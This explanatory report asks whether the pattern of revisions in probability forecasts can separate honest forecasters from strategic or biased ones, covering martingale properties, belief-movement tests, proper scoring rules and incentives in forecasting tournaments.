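# Can a Pattern of Belief Revisions Tell Honest Forecasters from Strategic Ones?

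## Why a published forecast may differ from a belief

A probability forecast is a number that expresses how likely an undecided event is, such as a 30% chance of rain tomorrow or a 75% chance of a recession by the summer. Meteorologists, economists and members of online forecasting sites publish these forecasts. When a question stays open for months, they usually change their forecasts as news comes in. One forecaster's dated series of forecasts on one question is a revision history. Most readers assume that each number is what the forecaster believed on that date. But forecasters also have reputations to protect and sometimes prizes to win, so they may gain more by publishing a number they don't believe. Whether an outsider can detect this from the revisions is a harder question than it first appears.

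### Bob and the recession

In *Epistemic incentives and sluggish updating*, the computer scientist Paul Christiano (2018) described a forecaster called Bob. In January, Bob says that a recession this summer is 75% likely. By February, he believes the probability is 50%. If he publishes 50%, he gives up the credit he would have received if the recession came. If he stays at 75%, he keeps an even chance of looking smarter than Alice, a rival who gave a lower figure. He may have to lower his forecast later, but that would be only slightly more embarrassing than lowering it now.

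Bob therefore does best to stick with 75% if people will judge him only on January's forecast, and to go straight to 50% if they will judge him only on February's. Real audiences remember both, so he publishes a number in between, which is 70% in Christiano's example.

Anyone who understands how Bob reports can now predict the direction of his later revisions. He believes 50%, and that should also be the average of the beliefs he expects to hold later. If he expected to believe 40% next month, he ought to believe 40% already. His published 70% therefore has, on average, another 20 points to fall before it matches his belief. Bad economic news could lift his belief back to 70% or higher, as Bob hopes, but an onlooker who bets on further cuts to his forecast will still win more than they lose. This report uses the term "sticky reporting" for Bob's habit of publishing only part of a change in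 belief, in this case 5 points out of 25, and then making later revisions in the same direction.

Christiano thought that forecasters commonly revise their numbers too gradually. If Bob said 70% and Alice said 50%, he would expect their numbers to move slowly towards each other. Two honest and rational people would revise at once, and by enough that nobody could predict which of them would end up with the higher number. He also thought that some forecasters do something worse, holding at 75% until the last moment they can defend it and only then lowering their number. This leaves readers with the wrong number for longer, and a single late drop is harder to spot than a gradual decline.

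The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in a reply to Christiano, objected to the word "sluggish" because it suggests that Bob learns slowly. Bob is hiding what he has learned, which Mowshowitz called dishonest update reporting. Mowshowitz also said that Christiano's calculation of Bob's best strategy leaves out any consequences Bob might face for lying and any harm to the people who rely on the number. He had once worked at a financial firm that told new staff on their first day that it would fire anyone it caught lying, about a probability estimate or anything else, so reporting 70% there would be a bad choice for Bob.

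Mowshowitz is surely right about the example as written, since someone who believes 50% and publishes 70% is misreporting. But Christiano did not think most real cases look like that. He expected the incentive to work mainly through unconscious bias, so that a person in Bob's position comes to believe something like 70%. Mowshowitz was writing about someone who misreports knowingly. Both kinds of forecaster probably exist, and they would publish the same numbers.

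### Hurricane forecasters

The US National Hurricane Center openly follows a version of Bob's rule. In *Introduction to the NHC Forecast Process*, Berg and Brown (2011) explained to people from coastal communities that the previous official track strongly constrains the next one. Forecasters normally move the track in small increments, because a big change that they then have to reverse "can damage credibility". They make sudden changes only when they really have to. The policy was still in force more than a decade later, when Zelinsky, Onderlinde and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Improved “First-Guess” Forecast Guidance for National Hurricane Center Forecasters* that official forecasts must keep continuity from one to the next to maintain public confidence, whereas model developers often care only about accuracy.

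Although this sounds like sticky reporting by an institution, the example Berg and Brown chose makes that less certain. On 6 July the official track for Hurricane Dennis ran to the far west of the Florida panhandle, close to the average of the computer models. Six hours later the models shifted sharply west, towards New Orleans, but the forecasters moved their track only as far as Alabama. Twelve hours after that, most of the models shifted back east, leaving the official track near the middle of them and very close to the path the storm took.

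A forecaster who followed the models all the way to New Orleans would have been wrong. If you know that the models' predictions fluctuate, you should *believe* only part of each swing, so publishing a small change is honest. The Center's forecasters chose this example themselves, so it doesn't show how often the small change is better. It does show that caution about credibility and caution about noisy evidence can lead to the same small change in the published forecast.

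### How far a belief should move

To call a revision too small, one needs some idea of the right size. Bayes' rule supplies it. The rule is simplest in odds, where 75% is odds of 3 to 1 and 50% is odds of 1 to 1:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{\text{probability of the evidence if the event is coming}}{\text{probability of the evidence if it is not}}$$

Suppose a strong jobs report comes out in February. Reports this strong appear in 20% of months when a recession is on the way and 60% of months when none is. The fraction is 20/60, or one third, so Bob's odds of a recession fall from 3:1 to 1:1, and his belief falls from 75% to 50%.

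We can work backwards from Bob's published forecast to the evidence it implies. A forecast of 70% means odds of 7 to 3. Moving there from 3 to 1 takes evidence only about 1.3 times as likely without a recession as with one, but the jobs report was three times as likely without one. A reader who trusts Bob will conclude that February brought hardly any news, and so will be misled about the economy as well as about Bob's beliefs.

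Bayes' rule can also require very large revisions. *How a (Bayesian) Hawk Can Quickly Turn Into a Dove* uses the example of a coin with two possible models, one of them an extreme model in which nearly every toss lands heads. If tails come up 1% of the time under the extreme model and half the time under the other, someone who gives the extreme model a probability *q* and then sees a single tail should lower that probability to *q*/(50 − 49*q*). A probability of 90% would fall to about 15%. A central banker who starts at 90% and takes the hawkish option (tighter money) whenever the extreme model is more likely than not would therefore switch to the dovish option (looser money) after one tail.

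So a sudden reversal can be as honest as a small step. It doesn't always hurt the forecaster's reputation either, though Bob assumes it does. When Narayana Kocherlakota, then president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, publicly changed his mind about monetary policy, Slate's *Narayana Kocherlakota Is a Hero of Rigor and Honesty* (2012) praised him as a model for public servants. According to the column, people are usually tempted to keep their old position and explain away the data that contradict it. One columnist's praise is weak evidence about audiences in general, but Bob's premise is a guess about his audience and may be wrong.

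### Why calibration does not settle it

The standard check on a forecaster is calibration. She is calibrated if events she gives a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2012) calls this a minimal requirement and notes that a weather forecaster can meet it by announcing the long-run frequency of rain every day. It also reports Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra's 1998 result that a forecaster who knows nothing about the process that generates the weather can become almost perfectly calibrated by choosing her forecasts with a suitable random procedure.

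Bob could also pass a calibration test if, on many questions, he published only one fifth of every change in his belief. He would lower some forecasts from 75% to 70% when his belief fell from 75% to 50%, and raise others from 65% to 70% when his belief rose from 65% to 90%. If the two groups were equally large and his beliefs were well calibrated, the events he put at 70% would happen 70% of the time. He would be perfectly calibrated at that level, although none of those 70% forecasts would match his belief.

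The forecaster could be detected from his revisions, because forecasts that had just fallen would tend to keep falling and those that had just risen would tend to keep rising. This is the basic reason to examine revision histories, since calibration does not depend on the order of the forecasts.

Each revision has a timing, a direction and a size. Bob lowered his forecast by 5 points in February. We can also look at where the revision left him relative to the consensus, the average of the other forecasters' published forecasts. *Lumpy Forecasts* (Baley and Turen, 2024) found that professional inflation forecasters revise rarely but by a lot, and that they are more likely to revise, and revise by more, when they are far from the consensus. An earlier version of the paper noted that the periods without revisions continue even while relevant information is coming out. The paper explains the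 pattern with a model in which forecasters update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, but incur a penalty for every revision they publish and care what others forecast. If this model is right, an unchanged forecast is poor evidence that the forecaster still believes the same thing.

Marinovic and colleagues define an honest forecast as the forecaster's best estimate given everything she knows, public and private. A forecaster who wants to seem well informed may shift her published forecast towards the consensus to avoid bad publicity if she turns out to be wrong. A forecaster competing to be the single most accurate may exaggerate her difference from the consensus, because sharing first place with many others is worth much less than holding it alone. In their model, reporting her true estimate is best only when these two incentives happen to cancel out.

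### Strategy, bias and unusual evidence

Suppose, then, that a revision history looks odd. There are three quite different ways it could have come about.

The forecaster may be strategic, like Bob, and publish something other than her belief because she benefits from doing so. Or she may be biased, reporting her belief sincerely but updating it wrongly. Aeimit Lakdawala, an economist at Wake Forest University, interprets his findings on growth forecasts as bias. He argues that economists' ideological beliefs affect their forecasts without their noticing, and that this makes them neither incompetent nor dishonest. He points to their strong financial incentives to be accurate, which are a sensible reason to think them sincere, though their sincerity is still inferred, not directly observed.

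Alternatively, there may be nothing wrong with the forecaster, and the evidence may have been unusual. It may have arrived as a series of small pieces that all supported the same conclusion, or as one piece as decisive as the tail in the coin example.

This report calls a forecaster honest if her published forecast equals her belief at that moment, even if the belief is unreasonable. A forecaster who publishes her biased belief is therefore honest. Only the strategic forecaster is dishonest, so a test that detects only bad forecasting cannot show that a forecaster is strategic.

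Bob's step from 75% to 70% fits all three explanations:

| Forecaster | What February's evidence justified | What the forecaster believed | What the forecaster published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic | 50% | 50% | 70% |
| Biased | 50% | 70% | 70% |
| Unbiased and honest, with weak evidence | 70% | 70% | 70% |

An observer sees only the last column, so she can't tell from one revision which row she is looking at. To identify Bob, she would need the middle two columns, but forecasters seldom publish their evidence in a form that anyone could turn into a probability.

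A large number of revisions can help her with the bottom row. Weak news can keep pointing the same way on one question, but it is much less likely to do so across two hundred unrelated ones. She still has to be careful about what she counts as odd. Lewis (2023) points out in *Rational predictions often update predictably* that an honest forecast may be more likely to fall than to rise, provided the rarer rises are large enough to balance the falls.

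But more data of the same kind won't distinguish between the forecasters in the top two rows. The strategic forecaster and the biased one both publish 70% when they should publish 50%, and they may do it every time. The observer needs evidence from outside the revision history, most obviously about motive. Gemmi and Valchev (2026) argue in *Biased surveys* that professional forecasters exaggerate their true beliefs to stand out. Part of their case is that the distortion is absent from forecasts made without that incentive.

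A "walk-down", in which forecasts start high and come down step by step, can occur even when forecasters have no reason to please anyone. *Forecast Walk-Downs and Strategic Incentives for Bias* documents one in the growth forecasts of economists affiliated with the Federal Reserve System, who have strong incentives to be unbiased. Stock analysts at brokerage firms do have a reason to please the managers of the companies they cover, but a walk-down in their forecasts may not result from it.

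People with a motive to misreport do not always act on it. In *Looking into Crystal Balls*, Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani (2023) set up a laboratory game between reporters, who wanted to look well informed, and evaluators, who had to judge them. A large share of the reports were truthful even when the truth was not the reporter's best move. The evaluators had trouble working out the reporters' strategies and tended to take accurate reports for truthful ones. An audience with that habit would favor Bob if the recession comes, because his 70% would look better than a 50% from someone who published exactly what she believed.

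## What an honest sequence of forecasts looks like

In January, before the jobs report came out, Bob could have worked out how it might change his belief. Strong reports come out 20% of the time when a recession is on the way and 60% of the time when one isn't, so he had a 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 30% chance of seeing one, which would lower his belief to 50%. There was a 70% chance that the report would not be strong, in which case his belief would rise to about 86% by Bayes' rule. The average of the two possible February beliefs, weighted by their chances, is 0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 85.7% = 75%, the same as his January belief.

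The same thing happens with any other numbers, provided the forecaster updates by Bayes' rule. Her current forecast equals the average of the forecasts she expects to hold later, and mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. Honesty alone doesn't guarantee this property, because an honest forecaster can still be biased.

### Where the martingale property comes from

Let *A* equal 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and let $I_t$ stand for everything the forecaster knows at time *t*. Her probability is the expected value of *A* given what she knows, or $p_t = E[A \mid I_t]$. The law of iterated expectations, a basic result in probability theory, applies to anyone who will know more later than she does now. It says that today's estimate is the average, as she judges it today, of the better-informed estimates she might hold later. Applied to *A*, it gives

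$$E[p_{t+1} \mid I_t] = E\big[\,E[A \mid I_{t+1}] \mid I_t\,\big] = E[A \mid I_t] = p_t$$

The second equals sign applies the law, and the other two substitute the definition of a forecast. The law requires $I_{t+1}$ to contain all of $I_t$, so a forecaster who forgets last month's news can break the martingale property without meaning to mislead. According to *Threshold Martingales and the Evolution of Forecasts* (2021), the mathematician Joseph Doob gave the martingale result as his first example of a martingale in 1953.

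In his essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky turned this principle into advice not to expect any plan for gathering evidence to shift your beliefs, on average, in a direction you have chosen. If a strong jobs report would lower Bob's belief, a report that isn't strong has to raise it.

The property holds for probabilities but not for odds. Bob's odds of a recession were 3 to 1 in January, and in February they would be either 1 to 1 or 6 to 1, so his expected odds for February were 4.5 to 1. The property also fails for the logarithms of odds, as a reader showed in a comment on *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?*, an analysis of the forecasting site Metaculus. An observer who converts a good record into odds will therefore find drift in it.

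### Honest forecasts that fall month after month

Bob's January belief was more than twice as likely to rise as to fall. This was consistent with the martingale property, which fixes only the average of the later forecasts, because a fall would be 25 points and a rise only 11.

Questions with a deadline can produce much longer runs in one direction. An event with a constant hazard is equally likely to happen on any day if it hasn't happened already. If such an event has a 30% chance of happening within a year, the chance of a year without it is 70%, and the chance of six months without it is the square root of 0.7, or about 84%. After six quiet months, six months remain, so the forecast should be about 16%. An honest forecaster would publish 30% at the start, 23% after three quiet months, 16% after six, 9% after nine and 0% at the end.

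She could have foreseen that decline on the first day, so it may look as if she should have started lower. But there is another branch, in which the event happens during the first six months and her forecast jumps to 100%. Averaged over both branches, her forecast at six months is

$$0.163 \times 100\% + 0.837 \times 16.3\% = 30\%$$

In the first month, she has a 97% chance of lowering her forecast by about 2 points and a 3% chance of raising it by 70. If she revises monthly for a year, she will lower her forecast all twelve times on seven in ten questions like this.

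The blogger Scott Alexander described a decline of this sort in *Mantic Monday 3/14/22* (2022). Metaculus's forecast that Kyiv would fall to Russian forces by April 2022 had dropped from 69% to 14% in two weeks, falling almost every day. Alexander thought that if a stock fell for twenty days running, people would bet against the trend and stop the fall. He wondered whether old forecasts were lingering in the site's average, but Polymarket, a betting market without that problem, showed the same pattern. Perhaps forecasters were slow to accept that Russia was weak, or Ukrainian propaganda was persuading them a little more each day.

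A commenter replied that a forecast of whether an atom of iodine-131 will decay by 1 April also declines steadily until the atom decays or the date arrives. Nobody can expect to profit from this decline, because someone who bets against our 30% event at fair odds makes about 2 points in a typical month but very occasionally loses 70. Stocks can behave the same way, as another commenter noted on *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* When one company offers $200 a share for another trading at $100, the target's share price may jump to $170 and then rise slowly towards $200 as the risk of the deal collapsing shrinks.

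I don't think the deadline can explain all of the Kyiv decline, though.

With a constant hazard, a 69% chance on 28 February would have fallen to about 48% by 14 March if Kyiv held out, because 18 of the 32 days to the deadline remained. A constant hazard doesn't explain the other 34 points of the fall. Honest forecasters could have lowered their estimates that much because of news that the Russian advance was failing, or because they believed the danger to Kyiv was greatest in the first days. Forecasters who were slow to update could also have produced the fall.

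### Does every confident forecast drift?

Lewis, writing partly in answer to Alexander's puzzle, argued that honest forecasts tend to drift even when no deadline is approaching. His example was the 2022 French presidential election, in which Emmanuel Macron was a 60% favorite in January. A forecaster who thinks Macron will probably win should also think the next poll or economic report will probably look good for him, because good news is more common in worlds where he wins. So her forecast will probably edge up, say to 63%. Less often it will fall by more, say to 54%. If the rise is twice as likely as the fall, her expected forecast is still 60%.

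Lewis also considered what would happen if she suddenly learned everything. Her forecast would have a 60% chance of rising to 100% and a 40% chance of falling to 0%. Learning a little more is a small step toward learning everything, so he expected it to have the same kind of bias. On this view, only a forecast of 50% has no favored direction, and the further a forecast is from 50%, the more lopsided its future moves are.

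This is certainly true of the whole journey from 60% to the answer. It is less true of single steps. Suppose that each piece of news points to the right answer with probability *θ*, whichever answer is right. The chance that the next piece raises a forecast of *p* is then

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + (2\theta - 1)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

For a forecast of 60%, news that is right 75% of the time gives a 55% chance of a rise, and news that is right 55% of the time gives a 51% chance, barely more than even. One can even construct evidence that is equally likely to move a 60% forecast up or down by the same amount. Lewis's two-to-one example needs evidence that would probably look good for Macron even if he were going to lose. His argument therefore explains why records tend to end up on the side where they started, but the effect he describes would rarely produce twenty small moves in a row in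 the same direction, as a deadline easily can.

Yudkowsky took the opposite view in a public Facebook post that Lewis quoted. He complained that other people "slowly update in excruciatingly predictable directions", when a slightly better Bayesian would have jumped there years earlier and her beliefs would have followed a random walk from then on. If he meant that good forecasts always look like a symmetric random walk, he was wrong. His own essay doesn't support that claim, because it is only about averages. He may still have been right about the people he was watching. One reader took the post to be specifically about forecasts of AI progress, where Yudkowsky thought others had been slow.

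Another commenter on Lewis's post suggested a sensible way to combine the two views, by comparing the hypothesis that forecasters update correctly with the hypothesis that they update sluggishly. Drift is possible under both but more likely under the second, so it is some evidence of sluggishness. The commenter guessed that the drift on Metaculus was about twice as likely if forecasters were sluggish, but admitted that the figure was made up. If the two hypotheses started out equally likely, that ratio would raise the probability of sluggishness to 67%.

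The ratio must depend heavily on the question. For our 30% event, the honest forecaster and the sluggish one both cut their forecasts every month until the event happens, so the direction of their revisions hardly distinguishes them. Drift would be stronger evidence of sluggishness on a question where time alone changes nothing and news arrives in small, unrelated pieces. How common sluggishness is also matters, and *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* found little sign of it across about 1,000 yes-or-no questions. Forecasts that rose one day tended to fall the next, and only the questions with the most predictions showed slight momentum. However, those forecasts were medians of many people's predictions, and a median can show little sluggishness even if some of the individual forecasters are sluggish.

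### How much an honest forecast moves

The size of the revisions is a firmer standard than their direction. Someone who keeps making large revisions, such as from 35% to 78% and back to 44%, without becoming any surer is probably reacting to noise. The economists Augenblick and Rabin (2019) turned this intuition into an exact equation in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*.

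They measured movement as the sum of the squared changes in a probability *p* over a revision history. They measured uncertainty as *p*(1 − *p*), which peaks at 0.25 when *p* is 50% and falls to zero at 0% and 100%. Uncertainty reduction is how much this quantity falls from the first forecast to the last. For a forecaster with a correct prior who updates by Bayes' rule, expected movement equals expected uncertainty reduction, whatever kind of evidence she sees.

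The proof takes only a few lines. Suppose that she revises once, from *p* to *q*. Her excess movement is her movement minus her uncertainty reduction, and multiplying out the brackets gives

$$(q-p)^2 - \big[\,p(1-p) - q(1-q)\,\big] = (2p-1)(p-q)$$

While she holds *p*, the factor 2*p* − 1 is fixed. The martingale property makes the average value of *q* equal to *p*, so *p* − *q* averages zero, and so does the whole right-hand side. Each revision therefore has an average excess movement of zero, as does the sum of all her revisions. If the question resolves, her last forecast is 0% or 100% and no uncertainty remains, so her total movement must average $p_0(1-p_0)$, where $p_0$ is her first forecast.

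Augenblick and Rabin illustrated this with two fair coins, tossed one after the other, and a forecaster who wants to know whether both will land heads. She starts at 1/4, and four equally likely things can happen:

| Tosses | Her forecasts | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 25% → 50% → 100% | 1/16 + 4/16 = 5/16 |
| Heads, tails | 25% → 50% → 0% | 1/16 + 4/16 = 5/16 |
| Tails, heads | 25% → 0% → 0% | 1/16 |
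| Tails, tails | 25% → 0% → 0% | 1/16 |

The four movements average 3/16, which is her initial uncertainty, 1/4 × 3/4. The equation holds only on average here too, since no single record has a movement of 3/16. Now suppose she sees both coins at once. A quarter of the time she jumps from 25% to 100%, a movement of 9/16, and otherwise she drops to 0%, a movement of 1/16. The average is again 3/16. Whether evidence arrives in pieces or all at once affects the individual records but not the average movement.

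Squaring the changes is essential because otherwise their sizes could add up to almost any total for an honest forecaster, depending on how finely the news was divided. Imagine a forecast that starts at 50% and moves up or down one point at a time, with equal chances, until it reaches 0% or 100%. It takes 2,500 steps on average, so it travels an average of 2,500 points. With steps of a tenth of a point, it would travel an average of 25,000. The sum of the squared changes averages 0.25 in both cases.

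A small total on one question is also no cause for suspicion. For the event with a 30% chance of happening within a year, movement should average 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. With monthly revisions, the 70% of records in which the event never happens each have a movement of less than 0.01. The other 30% average about 0.68, which brings the overall average to 0.21.

The equation is weaker than the martingale property it comes from. At a forecast of 50%, the factor 2*p* − 1 is zero, so excess movement is zero whatever the forecaster does next. Someone who always went from 50% to 75% would violate the martingale property every time, but her excess movement would still be zero. From any other forecast, excess movement is positive on average if later forecasts tend to move back towards 50%, and negative if they tend to move further away. Augenblick and Rabin built their statistical tests on this tendency.

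### Forecasts of quantities

Economists often publish a single number for next year's inflation or growth rather than a probability. If that number is an expected value, the martingale property still holds, because the derivation also works when *A* is a quantity. The economist William Nordhaus used this property to show that revisions to efficient point forecasts average zero and are uncorrelated, as Wilkinson and Ferro explain in *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales* (2026).

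Augenblick and Rabin proved that for any sequence of expected values, however large the revisions, there is some situation in which an honest and perfectly rational forecaster would probably produce it.

An honest analyst's forecast of a company's profit can alternate between $2 million and $4 million for a hundred revisions. This looks absurd, but it can happen if the company has tiny chances of a huge loss and a huge profit. Suppose that whenever the forecast is $2 million, there is a 1 in 502 chance that the company will lose $1 billion, and otherwise the forecast rises to $4 million. Whenever it is $4 million, there is a 1 in 499 chance of a $1 billion profit, and otherwise the forecast falls back to $2 million. Each forecast equals the probability-weighted average of the possible next values, as an honest forecast should. All hundred revisions will follow the pattern about 82% of the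 time. If the extreme outcomes were $10 billion, with their chances reduced to match, the figure would be about 98%.

Few companies are like this, but an outsider who sees only a company's forecasts can't rule it out, because the forecasts contain no information about the outcomes that didn't happen. Milder versions are common. Lewis pointed out that the expected value of a young start-up will usually drift down, since most start-ups fail, but will occasionally shoot up.

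A probability doesn't have this problem because the outcome can only be 0 or 1, so the remaining uncertainty can be calculated from the forecast itself. A forecast that moved between 1% and 99% a hundred times would have a movement of about 96. An honest forecaster who starts at 1% has an average movement of 0.0099, so they would produce that much movement at most about once in 9,700 times.

To judge the size of revisions to a quantity, an observer needs some independent idea of the scale. The forecaster might publish the variance of her forecast. For an honest forecaster, the expected movement of the forecast equals the expected reduction in that variance. Firm limits on the outcome also help. If a quantity must lie between 0 and 10 and the first forecast is 3, total movement can't average more than (10 − 3) × (3 − 0) = 21.

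Another solution is to choose a threshold and ask for the probability that the quantity will end up below it, as *Threshold Martingales and the Evolution of Forecasts* does. The movement of that probability should again average $p_0(1-p_0)$. If the threshold is the median of the forecaster's initial distribution, her first forecast is 50% and the average is 0.25. When economists publish only a best guess, we can still check the direction of their revisions, but the size means little without information of this kind.

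### Correct priors and sincere reports

Bob's January calculation used his own probabilities. An observer with old records averages over what actually happened, and the two averages will agree only if the forecaster's probabilities were right to begin with. Augenblick and Rabin build this into their model by assuming that the forecaster's prior, the probability she holds before any evidence arrives, matches the true chance of the event.

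Suppose our forecaster gives a 30% chance to events that actually have a 10% chance of happening within a year. She is sincere and applies Bayes' rule perfectly, so after six quiet months she publishes 16%. In only about 5% of cases will the event have happened by then, taking her forecast to 100%, so her forecasts at six months will average about 21%, not 30%. An observer would see a predictable fall of 9 points and might take her for someone like Bob. *One Probability, Two Roles* (2026) makes the general point that coherent probabilities need not match the ones that govern events. An honest forecaster can therefore fail these conditions just because her initial probabilities are wrong.

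A record can also meet the conditions without revealing everything the forecaster believes. Wilkinson and Ferro proved that a sequence of probability forecasts, with the outcome added at the end, is a martingale exactly when every forecast is the best possible one given some growing body of information. That information can be less than what the forecaster knows. If she hears a reliable rumor in March and leaves it out of every later forecast, her numbers will match those of an honest colleague who never heard it, whether she overlooked the rumor or decided to keep it to herself.

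## What scoring rules and contests reward

A forecaster may gain by keeping a rumor to herself, or by publishing 70% when she believes 50%, depending partly on how her forecasts earn her money or standing. Forecasting sites and tournaments usually award points using a scoring rule, a formula that compares the forecast with what happened.

The two best-known rules are the Brier score and the logarithmic score. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to whatever happened. It is never above zero, and higher is better. If Bob says 70% and the recession comes, his Brier score is 0.3² = 0.09 and his logarithmic score is −0.36. If it doesn't come, they are 0.49 and −1.20.

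Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster gets her best expected score by reporting the probability she believes. A simpler rule, which awards points equal to the probability she gave to the actual outcome, is not proper. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* shows this with a forecast of whether a fair die will land on six. An honest forecast of 17% earns 0.72 points on average under the simpler rule, but a forecast of 5% earns 0.80.

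### Why honesty gets the best Brier score

Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is *b* and reports *r*. With probability *b* the event happens and her score is (1 − *r*)². Otherwise her score is *r*². Her expected score is therefore

$$b(1-r)^2 + (1-b)r^2 = b(1-b) + (r-b)^2$$

She can't change the first term on the right, which is her own uncertainty. The second term is the penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only when *r* = *b*.

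If Bob believes 50% and reports 70%, his expected Brier score worsens by 0.04, from 0.25 to 0.29. His expected logarithmic score worsens by about 0.087. A 5-point misreport would worsen his expected Brier score by only 0.0025, one sixteenth as much. Proper scoring therefore deters large lies much better than small ones, and a modest outside benefit can be enough to make a small lie worthwhile.

### Scoring a forecast that changes

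Suppose Bob's question stays open for 180 days and his belief falls from 75% to 50% on day 30. If the site scores only his first forecast, he should honestly report 75% at the start. After that he can publish anything, or nothing, because no later forecast affects his score. If the site scores only his last forecast, he should be honest at the end, but he can report false forecasts before then without affecting his score.

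A third scheme scores his latest forecast every day and averages the daily scores. Each day is like a separate question with the same answer. His expected score for a day is best if that day's forecast equals his belief, so he should move to 50% at once. Staying at 75% for the remaining 150 days would add 0.052 to his expected average, and publishing 70% instead would add 0.033. Metaculus uses averages over time because they encourage forecasters to update.

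This works only if the weight of each day is fixed in advance. As Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, pointed out, the forecasting site Good Judgment Open averaged scores only over the days before a question resolved. They imagined an event with a 10% chance of happening within two weeks. If it doesn't happen by then, it never will, but the question stays open for a year. When the event happens, the first two weeks make up the forecaster's whole score. When it doesn't, they make up only 2/52 of it. Her best forecast for those two weeks is

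$$\frac{0.1}{0.1 + 0.9 \times 2/52} = 74\%$$

although she believes 10%. Sempere and Lawsen thought that the site's consensus on whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office by April 2021 looked like this, starting too high and then falling. They didn't think the forecasters were doing it deliberately, and one question can't show much either way.

Metaculus avoids the problem by giving zero points for every day between an early resolution and the scheduled closing date, and still counting those days in the average. This restores 10% as the best forecast, as long as the forecaster keeps returning to the question. The event from the previous section has a 30% chance of happening within a year. If a forecaster publishes a single number for it and never comes back, she earns points only on days when the event hasn't happened yet, when the remaining chance is lower. Her best single forecast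 is therefore about 17%, which an observer could easily mistake for her belief.

Impatience can also give forecasters a reason to misreport under a proper score. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, considered questions that can resolve "yes" early but can resolve "no" only at the deadline. A forecaster who prefers points sooner will care more about being right if the event happens early, so she should exaggerate its probability. Suppose she believes an event is 50% likely overall, with a 20% chance that it happens at the first of two possible dates. If she values points at the first date 50% more than points at the second, her best report is about 55%. Sempere and Lawsen quoted a leading forecaster who openly reasoned this way on another site. He said he probably wouldn't care about his predictions five years later, when the question could resolve "no".

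Hoga and Lehmann then looked for the effect in the records of 202 Metaculus forecasters. Among events these forecasters gave a 25% probability, those with a scheduled date happened 23.2% of the time, while those that could happen at any time before a deadline happened only 17.1% of the time. The difference remained after they balanced the topics and compared each person's forecasts across the two kinds of event. They also found support for their theory in questions that could be settled early only by being ruled out, where impatience should make forecasts too low.

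This is good evidence of a distortion, but not necessarily of a strategic one. A person who sincerely expects too much change will overestimate the chance that a government falls, which is the same error that impatience would produce.

### A prize for the best score

Many tournaments reward only the forecasters with the best total scores, so the forecast with the best expected score may not give the best chance of a prize. Suppose a contest has one question and one prize. A forecaster believes the event is 75% likely, and her rivals' forecasts range from 55% to 90%. If she reports 75%, she can't win, because the rival at 90% will beat her if the event happens and the rival at 55% will beat her if it doesn't. If she reports 95%, her expected Brier score gets worse by 0.04, the same amount as with Bob's misreport, but she wins if the event happens, which she believes is 75% likely.

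In *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (2007), Lichtendahl and Winkler analyzed a milder case, in which two forecasters care about both their scores and beating each other. They showed that a competitive forecaster should typically extremize, which means exaggerating toward 0% or 100%.

Some contestants do this openly. Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest to predict US college basketball games on Kaggle, a site for data science competitions. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) quotes an interview in which he explained that he had modeled the games and what his competitors would submit, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five.

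If forecasters can revise while a tournament is running, their position in the rankings also affects their incentives. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) describes forecasters in second or third place who abandon their true probabilities as the last few games approach. One who believes that a team has a 55% chance of winning might report 100% to try to overtake the leader. The suggested remedy is to collect all the forecasts in advance. That would stop forecasters from reacting to the rankings, but it would not stop Landgraf's method, which needed no rankings. It would also leave no revision history to examine.

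Sempere and Lawsen simulated a five-question tournament with prizes for the top three to see how much a contestant could gain by distorting her forecasts. A perfect forecaster facing 30 others won a prize 13.5% of the time if she was honest, 16.2% if she distorted one forecast and 17.3% if she distorted two. Distorting a single forecast gained her much less when the tournament had more than about ten questions.

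### Contests in which honesty pays

Witkowski and colleagues proved that if forecasts and outcomes alone determine a contest's winner, honest reporting cannot be strictly better than every alternative. Once the rivals' forecasts are fixed, a forecaster's entry affects her chances only by determining which combinations of outcomes would make her win. There are finitely many such combinations but infinitely many possible entries, so some false entries must win in exactly the same cases as a true one.

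Their solution is to add a lottery. They built on Kilgour and Gerchak (2004), in *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*, who proposed paying each forecaster according to how far her score exceeds the average of the others. In the lottery, with *n* forecasters and one question, forecaster *i* wins the prize with probability

$$\frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{n}\left(R_i - \text{average of the others' } R\right)$$

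where *R* is a proper score between 0 and 1, such as 1 minus the Brier score. Her rivals' scores are outside her control, so the only way to improve her chance is to improve her own expected score, and honesty does that best.

Suppose she has just two rivals in the one-question contest, one at 55% and one at 90%. By her own estimate, her chance of winning the lottery is 34.4% if she reports 75% and 33.0% if she reports 95%. Honesty is now slightly better, but being the best forecaster barely raises her chance above one in three.

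With many questions, the organizers can run a separate lottery for each one and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. If the questions are independent, the best forecaster's chance of winning approaches 100% as the number of questions grows, but getting close can take a very large number. *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (Frongillo, Lladser and colleagues, 2023) studied a different lottery, where a forecaster's chance of winning grows exponentially with her total score. It needs far fewer questions, but it makes forecasters only approximately honest.

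Organizers don't seem to want either method. In *WOMAC*, Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025) said they knew of no meaningful competition that had used one, and thought the randomness was an important reason. They proposed scoring forecasters against a combination of their most accurate rivals' forecasts, which is less noisy than the outcomes. Their method needs no lottery, but it was too complicated for them to analyze its incentives directly.

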